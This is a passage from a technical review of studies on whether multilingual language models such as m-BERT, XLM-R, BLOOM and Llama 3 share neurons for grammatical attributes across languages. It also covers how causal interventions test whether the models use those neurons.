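For a single pair of languages, seven shared neurons would pass the usual 5% threshold. But 37 languages form 666 pairs, and about two dozen of these would reach seven by chance. Stańczak and colleagues therefore used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps the risk of even one false positive at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the lowest with 0.05/t, where t is the number of tests, then the next with 0.05/(t − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is too high.

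### The top 50 neurons in 43 languages

Stańczak and colleagues used text in 43 languages, annotated for part of speech and 13 morphological attributes. They used the latent-variable probe to rank the neurons in the last layer of m-BERT and of two sizes of XLM-R, and kept the top 50 for each language and each of these 14 categories. Like Wang and colleagues, they put all forms of a word in the same data split.

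On average, about 20% of the top 50 neurons overlapped, or ten neurons. The share of language pairs with a significant overlap varied greatly:

| Category | Language pairs | m-BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
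| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| Comparison | 10 | 20% | 90% | 50% |
| Polarity | 3 | 33% | 67% | 33% |

Across all 14 categories, about 14% of m-BERT's 3,196 comparisons were significant, and more than half of these were for number. Languages seem to share neurons for number in m-BERT, but the evidence is much weaker for other attributes.

These percentages probably understate how much languages share neurons, because the correction is strict. If Stańczak and colleagues applied it to each category separately, a pair of languages needed 12 shared neurons to count as significant for number or part of speech in m-BERT. A pair sharing ten would fail, even though chance produces an overlap that large in fewer than one in a thousand pairs. For polarity, which has only three pairs, eight shared neurons would be enough, so the percentages for different categories are not strictly comparable.

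However, a shared neuron does not necessarily work the same way in both languages. Its activation could be high for plurals in one and low for plurals in the other, and it would still count as shared.

### Related languages, training data and model size

Languages of the same genus, such as the Baltic languages, tended to share more neurons than unrelated ones. Overlap generally rose with syntactic similarity. This correlation was highest for animacy, but nearly all the sampled languages with that attribute were Slavic, so it is weak evidence about languages in general.

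Overlap was usually lower for attributes with more values, though not for number and person. One likely reason is that 50 neurons have to cover more distinctions, and those distinctions differ between languages. Finnish has about 15 cases and German has four, so the neurons for case cannot cover the same set of values in both languages.

Languages with more training text had much more overlap. Stańczak and colleagues think more data gives a model better representations, which are also more entangled across languages. Noise in the rankings could also be a cause. If languages with little training text also had fewer annotated words, their top 50 neurons would be less reliable and would match those of other languages less often.

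The effect of model size is less clear. Stańczak and colleagues conclude that XLM-R-large shares fewer neurons than XLM-R-base, and suggest that the smaller model has to reuse neurons because it lacks space. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, give a similar explanation for neurons that encode word meanings. In the table, XLM-R-large shares fewer neurons for most attributes but more for number and part of speech, which make up nearly half of all the comparisons. Across all pairs, about 42% of overlaps are significant in XLM-R-large and 30% in XLM-R-base. XLM-R-large has 1,024 neurons per layer, which lowers the overlap expected by chance to 2.4, but this change is too small to explain why significant overlaps for part of speech rise from 27% to 70%.

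### The same layer under three rankings

Antverg and Belinkov compared languages by their top 100 neurons at layer 7 of m-BERT. With the Probeless ranking, Spanish and French shared 70 of these neurons for number, more than five times the 13 expected by chance. LCA gave less overlap, and the Gaussian ranking gave almost none. The model and text were the same each time, so the differences come entirely from the ranking method.

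The Gaussian method may hide neurons that languages share, because its greedy search avoids picking near-duplicates. If two neurons are nearly interchangeable, the search may pick one for Spanish and the other for French. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the lack of consistency may be a weakness of the method.

Probeless may exaggerate sharing because it favours neurons with large activations. Such a neuron could rank highly in every language, and for every attribute, without being specialised for number. Comparing number in Spanish with tense in French would help detect this, since any overlap could not come from a shared code for number. In XLM-R, Antverg and Belinkov found at least as much overlap as expected by chance for every pair they compared, including pairs of different attributes. They infer that some neurons encode several attributes. In m-BERT, some pairs overlapped less than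 expected by chance, so neurons that rank highly for everything cannot fully explain the results there.

Even if two languages share a signal perfectly, their top 50 neurons can overlap little when every neuron carries an equal part of it. Random variation in the data then determines each language's top 50, and the two lists would share only about three neurons.

Ranking the neurons twice for one language, on separate halves of the data, would show how consistent the ranking is. If the two Spanish lists barely agree, a low overlap between Spanish and French is weak evidence that the languages use different neurons. Neither study of m-BERT reports this check.

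### Overlap from layer to layer

Wang and colleagues applied the latent-variable probe to seven layers of the smallest BLOOM model, which also has 1,024 neurons per layer. Overlap for number and gender was highest at layers 13 and 17 of 25. Overlap for case averaged only 7% across the layers, barely above the 5% expected by chance. Overlap was much lower at the last layer for all 11 attributes.

This differs from m-BERT and XLM-R, where Stańczak and colleagues found significant overlap at the last layer. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models are trained. M-BERT has to reproduce the original word at each position, whereas BLOOM has to predict the next word. The neurons at BLOOM's last layer may therefore carry more information about the next word than about the current one. Studying only the last layer would have missed most of the sharing in BLOOM. Languages might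 likewise share more or fewer neurons in m-BERT's middle layers than in its last layer, but comparing the 70 of 100 at layer 7 with the results for layer 12 cannot show whether they do, because the ranking methods also differ.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether neuron overlap correlates with transfer between languages. They fine-tuned BLOOM models on English part-of-speech tagging and tested them on other languages. Across languages and stages of training, the correlation between overlap and tagging performance ranged from 0.53 to 0.64, depending on model size. In the two smaller models, however, overlap and performance both collapsed at one stage of training, when even English performance fell. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect the model's general condition rather than an effect of shared neurons.

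### Neurons that change the verb

The strongest evidence against sharing in m-BERT comes from an experiment that changes neurons instead of training a probe. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, studied agreement between subject and verb in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They gave the model a sentence such as *The doctor near the cars observes it* with the verb masked, and calculated

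y = P(*observe*) / P(*observes*)

Then they replaced one neuron's activation with its value for *The doctors near the cars* and calculated y again. The neuron's effect is the relative change in y, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 is an effect of 0.5.

For each language and sentence type, the comparison used the 30 neurons with the largest effects, out of 9,984. Two random sets of 30 would have an 8.6% chance of sharing at least one neuron. Within English, m-BERT's top neurons overlapped significantly between different types of sentence. Between languages, the overlap was significant only for some combinations of sentences in which other words separate the subject from the verb. In XGLM, a multilingual text-generating model, the overlap between languages was significant for every combination, though lower than within one language.

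Mueller and colleagues chose mostly related languages, reasoning that if these don't share agreement neurons, others are unlikely to. The overlap within English shows that the method can find the same neurons twice. Yet the effects followed similar patterns across m-BERT's layers in all the languages, which confirms that similar layer patterns do not require the same neurons.

The experiment does not rule out the sharing that Stańczak and colleagues found. Neurons that contain information about number may not be the ones that most affect the choice of verb. Thirty neurons are also only 0.3% of the network. In simple sentences, Mueller and colleagues had to change between 2.9% (Dutch) and 29.8% (French) of m-BERT's neurons together to get the largest effect, so languages might share many of the less influential ones. And a coordinate that ranked highly at layer 6 in English and at layer 7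 in French would count as two different neurons.

### Shared grammar in newer models

Research from 2025 and 2026 finds partial sharing in much larger text-generating models. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ranked neurons, meaning coordinates of layer outputs, by how much their activations differed between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They kept the top 1% in Gemma-3-4B, about 870 neurons, and compared the sets for subject-verb agreement across 90 languages. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 71.84% of these neurons, while some pairs, such as Tamil and Breton, shared none. Among the 57 languages with complete data on syntax, those with more similar syntax shared more neurons.

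Kryvosheieva and colleagues also did the check on separate halves of the data. In Gemma, the sets from the two halves overlapped by an average of 83% for English and 66% for Russian. The average overlap between English and Russian across types of agreement was only 9.99%, so noise alone does not explain the low figure, though it is well above the 1% expected by chance. The overlap between English and Chinese was 2.22%.

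Neuron sharing may also depend on when each language enters training. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that the later a second language was introduced, the fewer grammar neurons the two languages shared. When the second language was present from the start, the number of shared neurons did not correlate significantly with syntactic distance.

Other studies compare directions in a layer's space, which can reveal sharing that counts of single neurons miss. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examines the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B in 23 languages. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into a few directions from a large learned set. For each attribute and language, the study took the 32 directions that most affected a probe, and up to half of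 these were shared across languages. One direction was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

Setting a direction to a high value also tests whether it has the same meaning in each language. Brinkmann and colleagues did this while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing a single direction often changed the number, tense or gender of the translation, but for some attributes it often failed.

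Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied attention heads instead of neurons, in 29 languages. The heads that mattered for verb agreement were more similar among languages that mark it with endings. English was more like those languages in the third person singular, where its verbs take *-s*. The amount of sharing again depended on the measure, and was higher for the preference for the correct ending over the wrong one than for support for the correct form alone.

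Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested whether a direction learned in one language works in another. Let b be the vector for a sentence with a singular subject, s the vector for the same sentence with a plural subject, and a a direction of length one. They replaced b with

b + ((s − b) · a) a

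which changes b only along a. Training chose the a that made the model switch to the plural verb. They then used the same direction on sentences in other languages.

Across four models and 15 languages, directions for number and gender agreement found in one language worked in others better than in control tests, and worked best between languages with similar syntax. Model size, which ranged from 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, had no significant overall effect. Boguraev and colleagues had expected one, on the idea that small models are forced to share. They also cite a 2020 study by Chi and colleagues, which found that m-BERT represents syntactic relations in a subspace common to several languages. M-BERT could therefore share a good deal of grammar across languages even where its top-ranked neurons differ.

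## Whether BERT uses the neurons that the rankings pick

A probe may read information in BERT's activations that BERT does not use. Antverg and Belinkov raised this as their second objection to neuron rankings, after showing that a strong probe can make a poor ranking look good. A probe might find a verb's tense in 50 neurons while the later layers use other neurons for tense, or don't use tense at all. To find out whether BERT uses the neurons, researchers have to change them and check whether the output changes.

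Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, had already found unused information in BERT's last layer. A linear probe can use a word's vector there to predict, with 85% accuracy, whether the word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. When they removed this information from the vectors, BERT still predicted 94.2% of the words correctly, compared with 94.0% before. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, but its final step, which turns vectors into words, does not seem to need them.

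### Changing neurons partway through the network

Antverg and Belinkov ran sentences through m-BERT up to layer 2, 7 or 12. In the vector of each word that had the attribute, they changed only the top k neurons of a ranking. Then they ran the remaining layers and the output step, which picks a word for each position. They didn't mask any words, so m-BERT's task was mostly to return the words it had received.

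They measured how many outputs were wrong, and how many of those kept the lemma (the dictionary form) but changed the attribute, as intended. In a test of tense, *makes* should become *made*. *Make* doesn't count because it is still present tense, and *prepared* doesn't count because it is a different verb. An automatic analyser, spaCy, identified the lemmas and attributes, which limited the test to English, Spanish and French.

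Antverg and Belinkov changed the neurons in two ways. One was to set them to zero. The other was to shift them from the average for the word's current value towards the average for another value:

new h_j = h_j + α_j (q_j(z′) − q_j(z))

Here h_j is the activation of neuron j, z is the current value, z′ is the target value, and q_j(z) is the neuron's average activation over training words with value z. The strength α_j equals a constant β for the top-ranked neuron and falls on a logarithmic scale to 0 for the lowest-ranked. Antverg and Belinkov tried values of β from 1 to 12 on separate text. They chose 8 because low values produced few intended changes and high values produced more errors.

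A strength of 1 moves a neuron's activation by exactly the distance between the two averages, and a strength of 8 moves it eight times as far. If a neuron averages 1 for feminine words and −1 for masculine ones, a strength of 8 changes a feminine word's activation from 1 to −15. The experiment can therefore show that a set of neurons can control the output, but not that their ordinary activations do.

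### Why shifting works better than zeroing

For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the 50 neurons that Probeless ranked highest made 49% of the outputs wrong, and 37% of all outputs changed as intended. Zeroing the same neurons made 1% of the outputs wrong, and none changed as intended.

In most settings, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2 without affecting the output, and 200 to 300 at layers 7 and 12. The choice of ranking made little difference, and in some settings zeroing worked better with a reversed ranking. When errors appeared, m-BERT mostly produced common words such as *and* or *if*. With 600 to 700 neurons zeroed, most of the errors were meaningless punctuation.

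Taken alone, the zeroing results would suggest that m-BERT ignores half of layer 2, including the neurons that carry gender. The shifting results show that this is wrong. One reason zeroing fails is that other neurons carry the same information. Suppose a later layer adds up ten neurons, each with an activation of 1 for feminine words and −1 for masculine ones, and treats a positive sum as feminine. Changing five of the ten has these effects on a feminine word:

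| Change to five neurons | Sum of all ten |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Set to zero | 5 |
| Shifted with strength 1 | 0 |
| Shifted with strength 2 | −10 |
| Shifted with strength 8 | −70 |

The layer uses all ten neurons equally, yet the word stays feminine when five of them are set to zero. Zeroing all ten would only bring the sum to 0, which doesn't favor masculine. To change the gender, the shifted neurons have to outweigh the unchanged ones, which may be why m-BERT needed such a high strength.

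Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, found a similar difference in BERT when they changed whole vectors. They masked the verb in sentences such as *The boy with the keys locks the door*. They used one set of classifiers to build two methods, one that removes the subject's number from the final vector and one that switches it between singular and plural. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how fully it changed the subject's number and how little it disturbed the number of the other noun, *keys*. Switching scored 0.83 and removal 0.46.

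They attribute this to removal having no natural counterpart in language. *Boy* can become *boys*, but no English noun lacks number, so a vector without number doesn't correspond to any real sentence. The scores come from separate probes trained only on normal vectors, which may be inaccurate on vectors with number removed. BERT's own behaviour doesn't depend on those probes, though. It normally chose the right verb form in 98.6% of the sentences but got almost none right after most of the switches, which is strong evidence that BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb.

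### English tense at three depths

Antverg and Belinkov added neurons to the shifted set until the share of intended changes levelled off. For English tense in m-BERT, the shares were as follows, with the number of shifted neurons in brackets:

| Layer | LCA | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |

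Neurons at all three depths can change a verb's tense. The effect is largest at layer 12, where no later layer can undo the change. With LCA and Probeless, the effect is slightly larger at layer 2 than at layer 7, even though ten more layers follow layer 2. An English BERT gave higher shares and smaller differences between layers, with 47%, 50% and 55% for Probeless.

These figures don't show where the network uses tense. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a shift at layer 2 could pass through the later layers largely intact and take effect only at the output step. Unlike LCA on all 13 layers, the test ranks each layer's neurons separately, so it can't show which layer has the best neurons.

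The results for other attributes suggest that grammar is easiest to read in different layers from those where changing it has the most effect. Antverg and Belinkov tested eight combinations of language and attribute. With Probeless, layer 7 had the smallest share of intended changes in seven of them, although probes on whole layers of BERT do best on part of speech in the middle layers. Layer 7's share may be small partly because the effect there often levelled off after fewer neurons.

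Some attributes were hard to change in any layer. For English number, the best result in m-BERT was 17%, and for French tense it was 15%.

### Whether the shift favours Probeless

English tense is unusual because LCA produced the most intended changes at every layer. Over all eight combinations and three layers, Probeless did best in 19 of 24 cases and LCA in five. Probeless also tended to need fewer neurons. When Antverg and Belinkov tested the rankings with probes, Probeless usually did worse than both other methods.

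Neurons that are near-copies of each other could explain much of this reversal. A near-copy adds nothing to a probe that already uses the other neuron, but it still indicates the old value if the shift does not change it. Probeless ranks copies together, so the shift changes them together. The Gaussian search, which avoids copies, had the lowest or joint lowest share in 22 of the 24 cases.

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses. However, their test favors Probeless, because it shifts neurons using the same differences between averages that Probeless uses to rank them. For an attribute with two values, a neuron moves by its strength times its Probeless score. With a strength of 8, a neuron with averages of 0 and 2 moves by 16, but one with averages of 0 and 0.2 moves by only 1.6. The Probeless ranking therefore produces the largest total shift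 for any number of neurons. If LCA ranks the neuron with averages of 0 and 0.2 first because its activations are very consistent, the test hardly moves it.

The bias also affects two other results. Reversed rankings had no effect on m-BERT's output, but this test can't show whether m-BERT uses the neurons at the bottom of the Probeless ranking, because their averages are nearly the same for every value and the shift barely changes them. Probeless also caused more errors of other kinds than LCA or the Gaussian method. Antverg and Belinkov infer that it selects neurons that serve other attributes too, but a larger shift alone could cause the extra errors.

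Results from XLM-R suggest that the bias does not fully determine which ranking does better. Probeless did better than LCA in 11 cases, worse in eight and equally well in five. For English tense at layer 7, LCA produced 34% intended changes and Probeless only 9%, although both used the same formula. The neurons with the largest differences between averages are therefore not always the most effective ones to change.

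A fairer comparison would scale the shifts so that every ranking moves the vector by the same distance. Another option is to give each neuron the value it has in a matching sentence, as Mueller and colleagues did in their study of verb agreement. That would also keep each neuron within its normal range.

### Removing part of speech from whole layers

Antverg and Belinkov's shifts covered number, tense and gender, but not part of speech. The main evidence for part of speech comes from amnesic probing, in which Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT-base's vectors and measured how well the model still predicted words.

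Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts by training a linear classifier to predict the tags. If W holds its weights, with one row for each tag, INLP calculates a matrix P such that

W P h = 0

for every vector h. Multiplying a word's vector by P removes everything that this classifier used. Other directions in the space may still reveal the tag, so INLP trains a new classifier on the cleaned vectors, removes its directions too, and repeats this until a classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common tag.

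Removing directions can harm BERT even if they are unrelated to grammar, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. They did both removals at the last layer, for 12 coarse tags such as noun and verb and for 45 fine tags such as plural noun. Removing the directions for the coarse tags lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Removing the directions for the fine tags lowered it to 12.3%, compared with 56.5% for random directions.

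They also gave BERT the correct tags back as extra inputs and retrained its output step. Accuracy rose to 97.3% for coarse tags and 92.7% for fine ones, so most of the damage came from losing the tags. The comparison slightly overstates the recovery, because the same extra inputs and retraining also raise the unaltered BERT's accuracy by three to four points.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and could confirm only the result for coarse tags. For fine tags, the random directions now did more damage than INLP. They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per tag, the difference between the average vector for that tag and the average for all other words. LEACE also removes only as many directions as there are tags, and provably leaves no information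 that a linear classifier could use. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.12% before any removal:

| Method | Coarse tags removed | Random control | Fine tags removed | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, 2020 | 61.92% | 89.65% | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| INLP, 2025 | 72.95% | 90.21% | 14.60% | 4.86% |
| Mean projection | 86.87% | 94.05% | 65.39% | 93.85% |
| LEACE | 90.18% | 93.95% | 70.96% | 94.01% |

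The failed control in 2025 doesn't mean that BERT ignores fine tags, because the control probably deleted more than the INLP treatment it was supposed to match. INLP removed 765 directions in that run, compared with 585 in 2020. Removing 765 random directions from a space of 768 dimensions leaves almost nothing. INLP's directions probably overlapped, so removing them deleted less. In a version of the experiment with masked words, removing 900 INLP directions reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 440.

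The results of the gentler methods are easier to interpret. Removing 45 directions related to the fine tags lowered BERT's score by 23 to 29 points, while removing 45 random ones lowered it by less than half a point. BERT's output step does use part of speech, though far less than the INLP results suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

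In the zeroing experiment, by contrast, m-BERT could lose 200 to 300 neurons at layer 12 with no effect. The models and properties differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that BERT uses grammatical information along directions that combine many neurons, and that no small set of individual neurons is essential. If so, a neuron ranking identifies the neurons that contribute most to those directions, but many others also contribute.

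### Which words and layers depend on the tags

Removing part-of-speech information affects closed-class words the most. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words and removed the coarse tags, accuracy on determiners fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, and on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. For example, BERT predicted *final* instead of *a* and *rotate* instead of *and*. Mean projection and LEACE also did far more damage to determiners than to nouns. This is probably because knowing that a missing word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

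Elazar and colleagues also removed the coarse tags from earlier layers and ran the rest of the network on the resulting vectors. With unmasked words, removal at layer 11 caused the greatest loss, 41 points. They note that this conflicts with the account of Tenney and colleagues, which places part of speech in the early layers. With masked words, however, removal had the greatest effect around layer 3 and at layer 12.

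Removing the tags from low layers had little effect when the words were unmasked, but this may be misleading, because later layers can restore what INLP removes. Probes on the layers above the removal lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy on the tags when it was at any of the first seven layers, compared with 17 to 46 points when it was higher up. INLP deletes only what a linear classifier can read, and later layers can apparently use what remains to make the tags readable again.

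The neuron rankings may also miss the neurons that BERT uses to infer a masked word's part of speech from the context. The rankings and Antverg and Belinkov's shifts are all based on unmasked words, which BERT receives as input and mainly has to pass on, whereas BERT's training consisted mostly of predicting masked words.

### Feed-forward units in Llama 3

Later studies have changed individual units in Llama 3, a much larger model that generates text. Those units are inside the feed-forward blocks, so the results do not carry over directly to coordinates of BERT's layer outputs.

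In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) looked for units that influence the part of speech of the next word. They gave the 8-billion-parameter model unfinished sentences whose next word was clearly a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. For each unit, they estimated how strongly the prediction responds as the unit's activation rises from zero to its actual value. They kept the 5,228 of 458,752 units (1.1%) that were often influential and whose influence differed between the four classes.

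Disabling these units often changed the part of speech of the predicted word:

| Expected next word | Selected units disabled | Random units disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Adverb | 37.0% | 0.85% |

The averages are 41.2% and 3.6%. The model clearly uses the selected units, but this is partly because Saki Norouzi and colleagues chose them for their influence on its predictions. Random units are a weak control, since most probably have little influence. Disabling equally influential units that do not distinguish between parts of speech would show whether the selected ones matter for grammar in particular.

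The activity of the selected units also predicted the next word's part of speech better in higher layers. Classifiers trained on one layer at a time averaged 73% accuracy over the first five layers and 92% over the last five. This differs from the information that most BERT studies examine because it concerns a word the model has yet to produce.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs after short sentence openings such as *The secretaries near the cars*, which should continue with *have*, not *has*. About 200 feed-forward units, counting a unit separately at each word, were enough for this choice. The model's preference for the correct verb stayed almost as strong as usual when they replaced all the other units' activations with averages, and nearly disappeared when they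 replaced those of the 200 instead. Averages are a gentler replacement than zeros, which may lie outside a unit's normal range.

In these sentences, noun number appears in the middle layers and verb number in very late ones. At *secretaries*, the important units are mostly in the middle of the 32 layers. One of them, unit 4,140 in layer 17, responds to plural nouns in several languages. At *cars*, the last word before the verb, the most important units are close to the output. The top one, in layer 30, responds to singular nouns and to pronouns such as *it*. This order makes sense because the model has to identify the subject's number before it can choose a matching verb. But the two groups of units act at different words, so the result doesn't trace one signal through the layers of a single word.

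Arora and colleagues also compared feed-forward units with coordinates of the feed-forward block's output, which are more like the neurons in the BERT studies. Using an older method of estimating influence, they needed about 100 times as many coordinates as units to explain the model's choice. Like Gurnee and colleagues, they suggest that the reason is the non-linear function, which acts on single units but not on output coordinates. If the same is true of BERT, the rankings may include hundreds of neurons partly because those neurons are coordinates of layer outputs. Niu and colleagues provide some evidence for this, since they traced much of BERT's choice between *this* and *these* to two feed-forward units.
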